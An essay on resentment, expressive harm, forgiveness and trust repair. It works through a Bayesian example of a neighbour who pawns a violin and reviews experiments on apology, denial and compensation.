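P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) begins with how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the contempt will cause a kind of resentment that the accident won't. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book about the essay, compares this with Justice Holmes's remark that even a dog knows the difference between a stumble and a kick. The dog may only be working out whether to run or fight, but people also care how much they matter to the person who hurt them. Strawson called responses such as resentment and gratitude "reactive attitudes", and thought they were reactions to the quality of other people's will.

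Jeffrie Murphy and Jean Hampton developed the idea in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988). Murphy described moral injuries as messages, such as "I count but you do not". Hampton argued that someone who wrongs you treats you as worth less than you are. In her view, the wrong cannot lower your real worth, which is equal to everyone else's and nobody can take away, but it damages the recognition of that worth. She defended punishment as a way to reassert your worth. *Moral Grounds for Forgiveness* adds that the damage can be a matter of life or death, because other people may treat someone very badly once they stop seeing her as a moral equal.

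American lawyers took up a similar idea after *Shaw v. Reno* (1993), a Supreme Court case about voting districts. North Carolina had created a congressional district with a narrow black majority, 160 miles long and often no wider than the motorway it followed. The voters who challenged it could not claim that white people had lost voting power, since white people were about 78% of the voting-age population and a majority in ten of the twelve districts. The Court still held that the state might have to justify the district under its strictest test. Pildes and Niemi (1993), in *Expressive Harms, "Bizarre Districts," and Voting Rights*, argued that the decision makes sense only if the Constitution protects people against expressive harms as well as material ones. On their reading, the state did wrong by appearing to let race override every other consideration.

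In *Expressive Theories of Law*, Anderson and Pildes (2000) define expressive harm in general terms as the harm a person suffers when others treat her according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes towards her. Suppose the people next door casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. The litter is ugly and you have to pick it up, but the expressive harm is their disregard for you. If the wind had blown the same bottles over from their bin, you would have had the same litter but no expressive harm.

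In this theory, people express attitudes through what they accept as a good enough reason for acting. A son may stay away from his mother's hospital bed because he has a contagious illness, or because he finds hospitals unpleasant. He does the same thing either way. Unpleasantness is a perfectly good reason not to watch television, but it is callous to treat it as a reason not to visit her. Similarly, the neighbour was entitled to want a loan, but he expressed disregard for you by treating his need for one as enough reason to take your violin without asking.

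An act can express an attitude that the agent does not feel. Anderson and Pildes imagine lawmakers who deny black citizens the vote only to please white constituents. The law expresses contempt even if none of the lawmakers feels any. They also describe a white man who arrives at a hotel, mistakes a black man in a business suit for the valet and hands him his car keys. He sincerely protests that he meant no offence, but the act is still an insult. What an act expresses therefore depends partly on how it fits with a community's history and other practices. This can differ from what the act is evidence of. A vote by one of those lawmakers would be weaker evidence than you might expect that he privately despised black people, but it would be good evidence of what he was prepared to do to keep his seat.

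### Whether the attitude matters apart from its effects

In *Expressive Theories of Law*, an article with the same main title as Anderson and Pildes's, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2000) doubted that the meaning of an official act bears on whether the act is right. He noted that a utilitarian can agree that officials should choose their words carefully, because words have effects. An expressive theory has to claim more than this, and Adler did not find the claim persuasive. As Anderson and Pildes describe his argument, he listed the considerations that might plausibly make an act right or wrong, such as welfare and desert, and found that almost none of them depended on what the act communicated, the main exception being the rule against lying.

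Anderson and Pildes replied that Adler had confused expression with communication. To communicate an attitude, you must intend other people to recognise it by recognising that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, but she isn't trying to tell anyone about it. Words also cannot always replace deeds. If a judge told a violent criminal that the state condemned his crime and then let him go, people would not believe that the state had condemned it. Anderson and Pildes also compared Adler's list to arguing that multiplication has no place in mathematics because it isn't a kind of number. In their view, expressive principles govern how we take welfare and desert into account, so we should not expect to find those principles on the same list.

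Adler, in *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, answered that the two sides had "failed to join issue". He had criticised only theories about linguistic meaning, and had neither attacked nor endorsed theories about attitudes that people express in other ways. His criticism is therefore largely irrelevant to the violin, because the neighbour was trying to keep the pawning secret. He was not communicating anything to you, so whatever the act expressed, it expressed without linguistic meaning.

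Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, mostly agrees with Anderson and Pildes but raises a more relevant doubt. He points out that a victim can suffer their kind of harm without feeling distressed or noticing anything. He suggests that the harm might be a loss of status, or might simply give anyone who cares about her a reason to protest. But the theory then combines the language of harm with a rule against acting for certain reasons, and he calls the result an "unnecessary mongrel". He would rather say directly that some reasons are impermissible.

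Blackburn also doubts that there is always a principle behind the attitude. Teenagers who shout to a friend late at night are inconsiderate because they haven't thought about the neighbours, not because they follow a rule about ignoring them. The man with your key might also say that he hadn't thought about you, but that would be a weak defence.

The choice of word also affects what counts as evidence. In *Testing Shaw v. Reno*, Ansolabehere and Persily (2015) ask whether districts like North Carolina's cause expressive harm, which they describe in terms of the signals these districts send to voters and their representatives. Researchers can study which signals voters and representatives perceive. But if the harm lies in the attitude itself, a survey finding that no voter had noticed anything would not rule it out.

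Blackburn seems right about the word "harm". If you never learn that your neighbour pawned your violin, he has still wronged you, and saying that he has also harmed you adds little. The choice of word doesn't affect what can be undone. He acted on that attitude on Monday, and bringing the violin back on Friday could not change that.

### The violin as evidence

The pawning also tells you something about what the neighbour is likely to do next. Suppose one neighbour in ten is untrustworthy, meaning that he will use other people's things when it suits him. Before Monday, the odds that yours is untrustworthy are 1 to 9. Suppose also that an untrustworthy person in his position would secretly pawn the violin with probability 0.5, and a trustworthy one with probability 0.02. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the act is if he is untrustworthy than if he is not, which here is 0.5 ÷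 0.02, or 25. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, you multiply the old odds by this ratio to get the new ones:

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid T)}$$

$U$ means that he is untrustworthy, $T$ that he is trustworthy, and $E$ is the evidence. The new odds are 25 to 9, or a probability of 74%.

Returning the violin counts only slightly in his favour, because many untrustworthy people would also return it, if only to avoid trouble. If a trustworthy person who had pawned it would bring it back with probability 0.9, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is two-thirds and the probability that he is untrustworthy falls to 65%.

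Now suppose he behaves honestly on later occasions when he could have cheated you, and that each honest act is 0.8 times as likely from an untrustworthy person as from a trustworthy one.

| What you know | Likelihood ratio | Odds that he is untrustworthy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.11 | 10% |
| He secretly pawned the violin | 25 | 2.78 | 74% |
| He returned it undamaged | 0.67 | 1.85 | 65% |
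| He has since acted honestly thirteen times | 0.8 each time | 0.10 | 9% |

After twelve honest acts the probability is still 11%, and the thirteenth brings it below the original 10%. But the evidence from that week still counts. If he had never touched the violin, the same thirteen acts would have lowered the probability to 0.6%. The odds against him are almost seventeen times what they would have been, and that ratio will stay the same however many honest acts he adds.

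This depends on each honest act providing new evidence. An untrustworthy person who knows you are watching would behave nearly as well as a trustworthy one, and the ratio might be 0.98. It would then take 140 honest acts to provide as much evidence as thirteen did before. Honest acts are better evidence when the person believes that nobody will check, but you are least likely to hear about those.

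If the violin burns in the pawnshop fire before he can redeem it, you are much worse off, but you know no more about him than you did after the pawning. You would still put the probability at 74%, because he never had the chance to bring it back. An act can therefore reveal a great deal and do little damage, and the reverse is just as common.

### What the neighbour believed

The estimate that trustworthy people would secretly pawn someone else's violin with probability 0.02 depends on what they think will happen. Suppose the neighbour was sure of redeeming it by Friday, because his employer had already confirmed the date of his bonus. More trustworthy people might give in then, telling themselves that you would never miss it. If the probability for them is 0.1 and the probability for untrustworthy people is still 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 5, and after the pawning your probability that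 he is untrustworthy is 36% instead of 74%. With the return counted as before, six later honest acts would bring this below 10%.

If he thought he would probably never be able to repay the loan, the act is stronger evidence that he is untrustworthy. Perhaps only one trustworthy person in two hundred would go ahead, compared with three in ten untrustworthy people. That makes the ratio 60 and the probability that he is untrustworthy 87%. Suppose he then wins the money on a horse and returns the violin on Friday. If we give the return the same weight as before, the probability falls only to 82%.

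According to De Mesel, in *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, Strawson's later writings explicitly make knowledge a requirement for responsibility, along with the ability to have done otherwise. But what an act shows about the agent's values depends on what he believed, whether or not that belief amounted to knowledge. A man who pawns someone else's violin, thinking it is his own because the cases look alike, has shown nothing about how he treats other people's property. Someone who tries to steal your violin has shown a lot about that, even if he takes his own by mistake.

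The neighbour's confidence may make less difference to what he expressed. He was still willing to risk your violin without asking you, and his confidence may have been unjustified. Anderson and Pildes count negligence and recklessness among the ways people express disregard without meaning to. So you could conclude that he is probably trustworthy and still be angry about what he did on Monday.

### Costly and binding acts

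Anyone can claim to be trustworthy. The economist Michael Spence explained in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) how an act can be more informative than a claim. In a simple version of his model, some job applicants produce 2 and others 1, and employers cannot tell in advance which are which. Each unit of education costs the more productive applicants 0.5 and the others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises an applicant's pay by 1. It costs the more productive applicants 0.75, so they get it, and the others 1.5, so they don't. Employers can therefore correctly identify the more productive applicants by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

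Education is evidence of an applicant's productivity only if it is harder for unproductive applicants to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, it would show only who had the means to get it. For the same reason, you learn little from a rich neighbour's expensive present.

Suppose the neighbour now openly asks to borrow the violin and offers a $1,000 deposit that you can keep if it doesn't come back. If trustworthy borrowers return a violin nine times in ten and untrustworthy ones six times in ten, the deposit costs a trustworthy borrower $100 on average and an untrustworthy one $400. If borrowing the violin is worth $200 to either of them, only the trustworthy one has reason to make the offer. If the deposit were only $100, both would have reason to offer it, so the offer wouldn't help you tell them apart.

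In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling wrote about acts that bind the agent. He observed that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, even though it sounds like a right nobody would want. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign contracts, because others would have no reason to believe its promises.

Binding yourself can make you reliable without showing that you are trustworthy. If a neighbour borrows your violin and signs a contract with a ruinous penalty for keeping it, he will return it whatever his values are, so you learn almost nothing about them when he does. You learned more from his willingness to sign, because signing would have been foolish if he was planning to keep the violin.

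Someone who closes off a choice usually shows more about what she wants than someone who can still go back, which connects the signal account with the account based on lost choices. An employee who threatens to resign may be bargaining, but one who has resigned probably means it. You would have learned more about the neighbour if he had sold your violin outright instead of pawning it. Suppose an untrustworthy person would secretly sell it with probability 0.1 and a trustworthy one with probability 0.001. Both are less likely to sell it than to pawn it, but the untrustworthy person is 100 times as likely as the trustworthy one to sell it, so you would put the probability that the neighbour is untrustworthy at 92%.

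The irreversibility of an act shows something about the agent's values only if he knew he was giving something up for good. If a man sells a violin believing he can buy it back next week, the sale shows much the same about his values as pawning it would. People also do irreversible things in a panic, and then the act may reflect the panic more than what they want.

### Misread and forced acts

You cannot unsee the pawn ticket, but you may have misunderstood it. Suppose your sister tells you a month later that the neighbour had asked her first, and that she told him you wouldn't mind but forgot to mention it to you. He thought he had permission. He does not need thirteen honest acts to restore your opinion of him, because you lowered it over a secret pawning that never happened. You should go back to the odds you started with.

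His own word would be weaker evidence, since untrustworthy people have reasons to invent such a story. If a trustworthy person in his position would tell it with probability 0.6 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.3, hearing it lowers the probability that he is untrustworthy only from 74% to 58%. Your sister's confirmation accounts for the rest of the drop, provided she isn't covering for him.

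Later good behaviour can only outweigh what an act showed, but correcting a mistake about what the act was can remove the inference altogether. The signal account is therefore wrong if it says that nothing can reverse a signal. This gives people a reason to ask for an explanation before they draw a conclusion, especially one that would end a friendship and with it the chance to hear the explanation later.

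Forced acts are harder because they happened as they appeared. Suppose the neighbour had to pay a debt that evening or somebody would hurt his daughter. If 45% of trustworthy people and 50% of untrustworthy people would have taken and pawned the violin under that threat, his doing so raises the probability that he is untrustworthy only from 10% to 11%. Strawson listed pleas of this kind, such as "they left him no alternative", among the considerations that show an injury did not come from ill will. He separated these pleas from reasons to stop regarding someone as fully responsible. Those reasons may be temporary, or they may, as the Open University's course on the essay puts it, come from who or how the person is, as with a child or an addict.

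An act done under pressure can still be evidence of something other than the belief it expresses. In "The Power of the Powerless" (1978), Václav Havel described a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who put the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window. The greengrocer was not especially interested in the workers of the world and put up the sign to avoid trouble. Anyone who saw it learned that he was willing to obey.

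The neighbour's excuse also covers only what the threat made him do. Nobody was threatening him on Saturday, when he could have knocked on your door and told you everything. If he said nothing for a year, his silence is further evidence about his values, and he can't easily blame it on the men who wanted their money.

### People who have changed

The pawning was evidence of what the neighbour was like that week. You probably want to know what he is like now, and people change. Suppose that every year 18% of untrustworthy people become trustworthy and 2% of trustworthy people become untrustworthy, so that the untrustworthy remain one-tenth of the population. If you thought there was a 65% chance that he was untrustworthy when he returned the violin, and you have heard nothing of him since, your estimate should fall to 28% after five years and 16% after ten.

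These rates are invented, but any steady rate of change in both directions has the same effect. You still know what the man was like when he pawned your violin, but each year that knowledge is a less reliable guide to the man next door as he is now. An employer who refuses to hire someone over a theft committed thirty years ago may be misjudging the applicant, even if the employer is right about the theft.

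Some acts are also evidence of traits that change slowly or hardly at all, and that evidence stays useful for longer. People can't prove they have reformed just by saying so, since those who haven't will say the same. Spence's reasoning applies here too. A former gambler who gives his wife sole control of the bank account has made a sacrifice that would be much greater if he still meant to gamble.

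Evidence about the neighbour's present character does not settle what he owes you for the past. If he has become scrupulously honest over ten years but has never mentioned the violin, you may be happy to lend him another one and still feel that he owes you something.

### The claim that a wrong leaves standing

Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, gives an account of what is outstanding that starts with a puzzle about resentment. In her view, resentment rests on three judgments: that the act was wrong, that you can expect better of the person who did it, and that nobody should treat you this way. If you drop any of them, you are excusing the offender, or giving up on the offender or on yourself. Someone who says "you really can't expect any better of her" has lowered their opinion of the offender without forgiving her. Taking a pill to get rid of the resentment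 would not be forgiveness either. But if you keep all three judgments, it is hard to see why you would stop being resentful.

She answers that the three judgments normally support a fourth, which is that a wrong nothing has marked as wrong stands as a claim that the victim may be treated this way. Resentment protests against that claim. If the neighbour sincerely apologises, he withdraws the claim, and you can stop protesting without changing your mind about the act, him or yourself.

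Hieronymi answers the objection that a past event cannot make a claim now. She says that actions carry meaning because someone chose them, which is why people don't resent accidents, and that later events can change that meaning. If your husband leaves you, your wedding vows no longer mean to you what they once did, even if you still believe he was sincere at the time. She admits that her account is largely metaphorical, but most people would recognise the situation she describes, in which everyone carries on as though nothing had happened and the victim feels that only her anger still shows she was wronged.

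A tougher critic might say that only an insecure person would feel threatened by what a man with a pawn ticket thinks of her. According to Hieronymi, Hampton held something like this. For Hampton, a victim forgives when she stops feeling threatened and stops treating the offence as evidence that the offender's soul is rotten. Hieronymi answers that being indifferent to what someone thinks of you is partly being indifferent to him. She also says that you can forgive someone while thinking she is, unfortunately, still rotten. This last point seems right, and it helps to separate the claim from the evidence. An apology from your neighbour may settle the wrong he did you but leave you with a low opinion of his character.

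Hieronymi's account fits best when someone other than the wrongdoer knows about the wrong. She describes the claim as persisting in "social space", and a pawning that only the neighbour knows about has hardly entered it. If you never find out, he has still acted on a contemptuous attitude, but it is a stretch to say that a claim about you stands between the two of you. He may still feel such a claim himself, and that could eventually lead him to confess.

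Hieronymi mentions punishment, restitution and public condemnation as ways to answer the claim besides an apology. She also suggests that strong support from the community might allow a victim to forgive someone who never repents, which matters most when the offender is dead. Payment can help too, if the person paying acknowledges what it is for. Anderson and Pildes note that courts award nominal damages for violations of constitutional rights even when nobody can show an actual injury. An award of one dollar expresses recognition of the wrong, though it doesn't compensate anyone. The neighbour who leaves cash in the violin case every month has paid you in full without acknowledging anything, so he could go on paying for years and never withdraw the claim.

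### What an apology can retract

An apology can withdraw the claim, but it cannot remove the deed or change the attitude the neighbour acted on that Monday. He can say that he no longer holds that attitude and is ashamed that he ever did, but he would be describing himself as he is now.

To withdraw the claim, he has to apologise for the right thing. You resented that he used your things as if they were his, so it is not enough for him to say he is sorry that you were upset or that he put such a valuable instrument at risk. Hieronymi observes that a victim might reasonably respond to a misplaced apology with an explanation instead of forgiveness. Words may also not be enough, for the reason Anderson and Pildes gave about the judge. If he apologises warmly but keeps the pawnbroker's money, he has not convinced anyone that he has withdrawn the claim.

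Even a perfect apology is not enough by itself. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai asked what forgiveness can add if the offender's repentance has already put things right. Hieronymi replies that the offender cannot change the meaning of his act alone. When you accept his apology, you confirm his change of heart, and the two of you can then leave that meaning in the past. If you refuse, he may be able to seek that confirmation from other people who know you both. Arendt valued forgiveness because it releases people from the consequences of what they did, while Hieronymi is more interested in how the victim can forgive without pretending that the act was acceptable.

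Any damage also remains. If the violin burned, the neighbour's remorse will not replace it or restore any sleep you lost. Hieronymi thinks that a person who forgives agrees to bear this damage herself, without further protest or any demand for retribution. She gives this as one reason an offender cannot simply demand forgiveness. He can ask you to recognise that he has changed, but he is hardly in a position to tell you to absorb the damage he did. Her description suits losses that nobody can make good. If the neighbour can still pay for a new violin, you can forgive him and also expect him to pay. International law makes a similar division for states, and can require them to give "satisfaction", such as a formal apology, for injuries that payment does not cover.

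An apology is often weak evidence that someone is trustworthy. Its strength depends on how much more likely a trustworthy person is to apologise than an untrustworthy one (the likelihood ratio). Once you have found the pawn ticket, an untrustworthy neighbour has nearly as much reason to apologise as a trustworthy one. If nine in ten trustworthy people and seven in ten untrustworthy people would apologise, his apology lowers the probability that he is untrustworthy from 65% to 59%. Experiments are needed to measure how far people's trust actually recovers.

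A confession is different if you would never have found out otherwise. Suppose that 40% of trustworthy people who had pawned and returned a violin would confess unprompted, but only 2% of untrustworthy people who had done the same would. You then learn about the pawning, the return and the confession together, and the probability that he is untrustworthy comes to about 8%, slightly lower than before you knew anything. By these figures, you should trust him a little more after the confession, even though he can never make you unlearn what he told you.

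You can forgive someone completely without trusting him, though he may be sad that you still don't. You could accept his apology and stop resenting what he did, but leave your spare key with someone else. Hieronymi argues that to accept an apology, you need to believe that he is sincere and does not at that moment intend to do it again. You needn't believe that he never will.

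## Experiments on lost trust, apology and compensation

The numbers in the violin example are made up, but psychologists and economists have measured how people respond when someone lets them down, mostly in experiments with strangers and small sums of money. Some test whether people react to an intention separately from the loss it causes them. Others track how trust changes after the person who broke it apologises, pays compensation or starts behaving well.

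### Intentions apart from outcomes

In a trust game, the first player can keep some money or pass it to a second player, usually a stranger. Passing it increases the total, and the second player then decides how much to give back. If she gives back a lot, we can't tell from that choice alone whether she is rewarding the first player's trust, is simply generous, or dislikes unequal shares.

McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the game. In one, the first player could take a safe payment but chose to let the second player decide. In the other, the first player had no choice. Second players cooperated more often when the first player had chosen to trust them. Their options were the same in both versions, so this difference would not be expected if they cared only about outcomes. Falk and Fischbacher,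 in *A theory of reciprocity*, cite this among several experiments suggesting that intentions affect how kind people think an act is, though in their own theory the act's consequences count as well.

A first player who had no choice is like the neighbour who pawned the violin under threat, since you learn little about either from what he did. But the comparison doesn't isolate intentions completely. A first player who chooses to pass gives up a safe payment, and the second player may be responding to that sacrifice, even if the first player was only hoping to make more money. And because the experiment is about favours, it doesn't test how people respond to a wrong.

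People can also be angrier about a small harm than a large one. In 2009 a television programme named John Thain, former head of the bank Merrill Lynch, "The Worst Person in the World" because he had bought $28,000 curtains for his office with company money while cutting thousands of jobs. His pay of $83.1 million a year had caused much less anger. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) suggest in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* that people react to what such an act seems to reveal about the person as well as to the act itself.

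Researchers first asked 68 undergraduates about two men who had each discovered that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. The students thought beating the woman was the more immoral act, but the man who beat the cat had the worse character. They also thought beating a cat was less common, but this did not explain the difference. The researchers then asked 273 adults to each judge either the act or the character of just one of the men. The attack on the woman scored 80 out of 100 for wrongness, and the attack on the cat scored 73. For bad character, the woman's attacker scored 51 and the cat's attacker scored 61.

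In the last study, 81 adults compared two candidates for chief executive of an imaginary company. One wanted $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million a year and a signing bonus worth $40,000. Participants rated whom they would hire on a scale from −3 (the more expensive candidate) to 3 (the cheaper one). On average, they preferred the cheaper candidate when the bonus was cash (0.83) and the more expensive one when the bonus was a marble table (−0.54). Their preference for the more expensive candidate was stronger when the table had the cheaper candidate's portrait carved into it (−1.04).

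Each of these three groups had only 23 to 31 people, and nobody in any of the studies had suffered the harm in question. Participants' ratings of how much each request revealed accounted for about a fifth of the effect of the different bonuses, so most of the effect had another source, perhaps that participants found the table ridiculous. People can also be wrong about what an act reveals. Tannenbaum and colleagues mention research linking cruelty to animals with other antisocial behaviour, so participants may have been right about the man who beat the cat, but the researchers offer no similar evidence about requests for marble tables.

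### How far trust comes back

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, the participant had $6 to keep or pass to a partner. Money passed tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was fictitious, and the researchers had him return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants learned his decision even when they had kept their money.

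Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a written lie that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some received a promise that he would always return $9, some an apology, some both and some neither. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the lies and the later messages changed the share of participants who passed their money, according to the researchers' statistical model.

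| Comparison | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies against no lies, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise against silence, with no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Promise against silence, after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology against silence, with no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

In the third round, participants whose partner had lied to them were no less likely to pass their money than those whose partner had been equally selfish without lying. A difference appeared as the partner began to behave well. The model projects that about 89% of participants who had not been lied to would eventually pass their money, compared with about 52% of those who had been.

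Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers", but seven rounds are limited evidence for so strong a claim. Before their sixth decision, participants had seen the partner behave honestly only three times. Three honest acts would not have restored your opinion of the neighbour either, though thirteen would. The projected long-run loss of 37 points also has a standard error of 17, so the data are compatible with a much smaller loss.

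The researchers announced the last round before it began, and fewer participants passed their money in it, perhaps because the partner had no later rounds to behave well for. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from participants believing that honesty was in his interest, rather than from their thinking better of his character. After the game, participants rated him from 1 to 7 for trust, integrity, honesty and reliability. He averaged 3.48 when he had neither lied nor sent a later message, although he had just made five fair returns in a row, and 2.21 when he had lied and then sent nothing.

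Another series of experiments suggests that bad impressions are easier to change than good ones. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, asked participants to predict the choices of two "deciders", who could earn more money by giving someone else a greater number of painful electric shocks. A computer model generated the choices. One decider needed about £2.40 to inflict an extra shock, while the other would do it for about 43 pence. After every prediction, participants found out whether they were right, and after every third one they rated the decider from "nasty" to "nice". In most of the studies, they also rated how uncertain they were.

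In the second study, 163 participants gave the worse decider an average rating of 42 and the better one 81. Their average uncertainty was 33 for the worse decider and 24 for the better one. The researchers found the same pattern in an earlier study of 38 people and in a later one of 135, in which the deciders behaved less predictably. They had matched the choices so that an ideal statistical learner would learn equally well about both deciders, so the difference was not due to participants having less information about the worse one. In a fourth study, 220 people judged either deciders or basketball players, and their certainty about good and bad players did not reliably differ.

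A person who is less sure of an opinion should change it more when a prediction based on it turns out wrong, and the learning model described in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* works this way. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people find bad behaviour threatening, which makes them less sure of their beliefs and makes it easier to forgive someone they have misjudged. According to *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, a fifth study supports this explanation, because seeing someone behave badly also made participants revise their opinion of that person's unrelated abilities faster.

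Later researchers have found the same difference in other groups. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* reports it among men in prison, though it was smaller in those who had seen more violence. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* compares 20 untreated people with the disorder to 106 people without it. Overall, participants were again less certain about the worse decider, but the difference was much smaller among people with the disorder.

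These results count against the idea that a bad impression is permanent, but they don't show that it goes away. In the second study, participants trusted the worse decider with an average of $3.36 and the better one with $7.15. Neither decider's preferences changed, so participants had no reform to notice. *Focusing on the positive or the negative* describes experiments in which one agent improved and another got worse. Participants who thought of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships changed their minds more about the agent who improved.

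The misdeeds in these experiments were also fairly mild. Siegel and colleagues wanted to study everyday behaviour, which they describe as "nasty or nice, not evil or saintly". Many decent people would accept money for a mildly selfish choice, so one such choice is weak evidence of bad character. Very few decent people embezzle, so a single theft may leave an impression that is much harder to revise.

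### Saying sorry and denying it

The promise in Schweitzer's experiment restored trust quickly, but a few rounds of honest behaviour by the partner restored nearly as much without it. If the partner had already lied, the promise helped much less at first. The apology alone made no reliable difference. The researchers note that it included no explanation, offer of repayment or mention of the lies. They add that most earlier studies asked people about imaginary wrongs, and that an apology may make someone more likeable without making others more willing to rely on him. Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, also used a trust game to separate the effects of apologies and promises, and found that the effect of an apology depended on whether a promise came with it.

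An apology may even do damage, because it confirms that the person did what others suspected. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether this depends on the kind of failure. They showed 200 business and management students a filmed interview with an accountant applying for a job. The recruiter said she had heard that the accountant had filed a tax return understating a client's income. In some versions the accountant was said not to have known the tax rules, and in others to have done it on purpose. The accountant either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

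Students generally trusted her more after an apology if the problem was incompetence, and more after a denial if it was dishonesty. The effect was strongest on their ratings of her integrity (a standardised coefficient of 0.44, where 0 means no effect) and weaker on their willingness to hire her (0.20). There was no reliable effect on how competent they thought she was. Neither response fully restored trust, judging by a comparison with a pilot study in which 71 other students rated her before and after hearing the accusation.

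Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by what people infer from single acts. Even a competent accountant can have a bad day, so people infer little about her competence from one mistake. But they tend to assume that honest accountants never falsify returns, so if she confesses to doing it once, they conclude that she is dishonest. They are also slow to change their minds when she later behaves honestly, because dishonest people behave honestly most of the time too.

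Denial may work only while there is doubt about what happened. In a second experiment with 444 students, the researchers added an official finding that the accountant was guilty or innocent. On average, a denial damaged trust when she was found guilty. But if the offence was deliberate, students mostly trusted her about as little after a false denial as after a truthful apology. The researchers call this an irrational reward for lying and suggest that managers should give people more reason to be honest. Only 74% of participants answered every question about the materials correctly, so some may have missed the finding of guilt or confused it with the original accusation.

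*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments on trust between individuals and reports that denial consistently worked better than apology after deliberate abuses of trust. In the paper's own experiment, which varied the evidence against a company accused of corruption, denial still worked better when the evidence was strong. In ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021), a researcher who studied press coverage of real companies in the week after a crisis explains that by apologising, a company admits it lacked integrity. Press coverage is only an indirect measure of trust, however, and companies that apologise may have done worse things than those that don't.

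The evidence on denial gives the neighbour a reason not to rely on an apology to restore your trust. But an apology can settle the wrong without restoring your trust, so the evidence does not show that he should deny taking the violin. Kim's students were not the accountant's victims, so she owed them nothing, and the researchers did not ask whether the students forgave her.

### Paying more than the loss

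A payment that more than covers a loss should leave the victim better off, but it may not make her trust the person who pays her. Desmet, De Cremer and van Dijk (2011), in *In money we trust*, ran four experiments on whether larger payments lead to more trust after someone takes an unfair share. The effect depended on what victims believed about the transgressor's intentions. Overpaying victims could increase their trust when they did not think he had meant to cheat them, but a larger payment did much less to increase it when they thought he had. The second and third experiments showed that deception mattered only because it led people to believe the transgressor had bad intentions. The fourth, a trust game, extended the result to payments well above the loss.

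Victims also consider why someone compensates them. In *On the Psychology of Financial Compensations to Restore Fairness Transgressions* (2010), Desmet and colleagues describe another trust game, in which larger payments increased trust only if the transgressor offered them voluntarily. If a third party forced him to pay, the amount made no difference to trust, though the victim received the same money. This fits the view that people treated the payment as evidence about him. If a court orders the neighbour to pay for your violin, the payment may compensate you fully without giving you any reason to lend him another.

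Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and van Hiel (2015), in *Is trust for sale*, found a similar limit in a scenario study and a laboratory experiment. Compensation helped restore trust after failures of competence but not after failures of integrity. Unlike Desmet and colleagues, they found no extra benefit from overpaying in either case. *What money can't buy*, by Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, reports four more studies in which overcompensation added nothing to the effect of an exact payment.

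In Haesevoets and colleagues' *More Money, More Trust* (2014), victims trusted a transgressor less when he overpaid them than when he paid exactly what they had lost. Observers trusted him equally in both cases. Perhaps the victims wondered what he wanted in return. Overpaying seems an unreliable way to restore trust, especially when the victim already thinks the transgressor is dishonest.

### When withdrawing a policy changes nothing

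In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini counted the parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose and eventually settled at about twice its original level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents went on arriving late just as often. There was no comparable rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

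One explanation is that the fine signalled how serious lateness was. Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, without knowing how much the staff minded or what the centre might do about it. A charge of 10 shekels suggested that lateness was not very serious, and parents did not forget this when the charge was cancelled.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two explanations. The first, which is close to this one, is that parents learned the centre was unlikely to do anything worse than impose a small fine. The second is that the fine changed how parents thought about lateness. Before the fine, staff who stayed late were doing parents a favour, and people try not to take advantage of favours. The fine let parents see the extra care as a service they were paying for, and they continued to see it as a service, now a free one, after the fine was removed.

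Habit may explain some of it too. During the twelve weeks of the fine, some parents may have arranged their afternoons around a later collection time and then kept to that routine. Seeing other parents arrive late may also have made lateness seem normal. The study cannot separate these explanations because every centre that introduced the fine changed both the incentive and whatever message it sent. It followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, so they might have returned to their earlier behaviour later.

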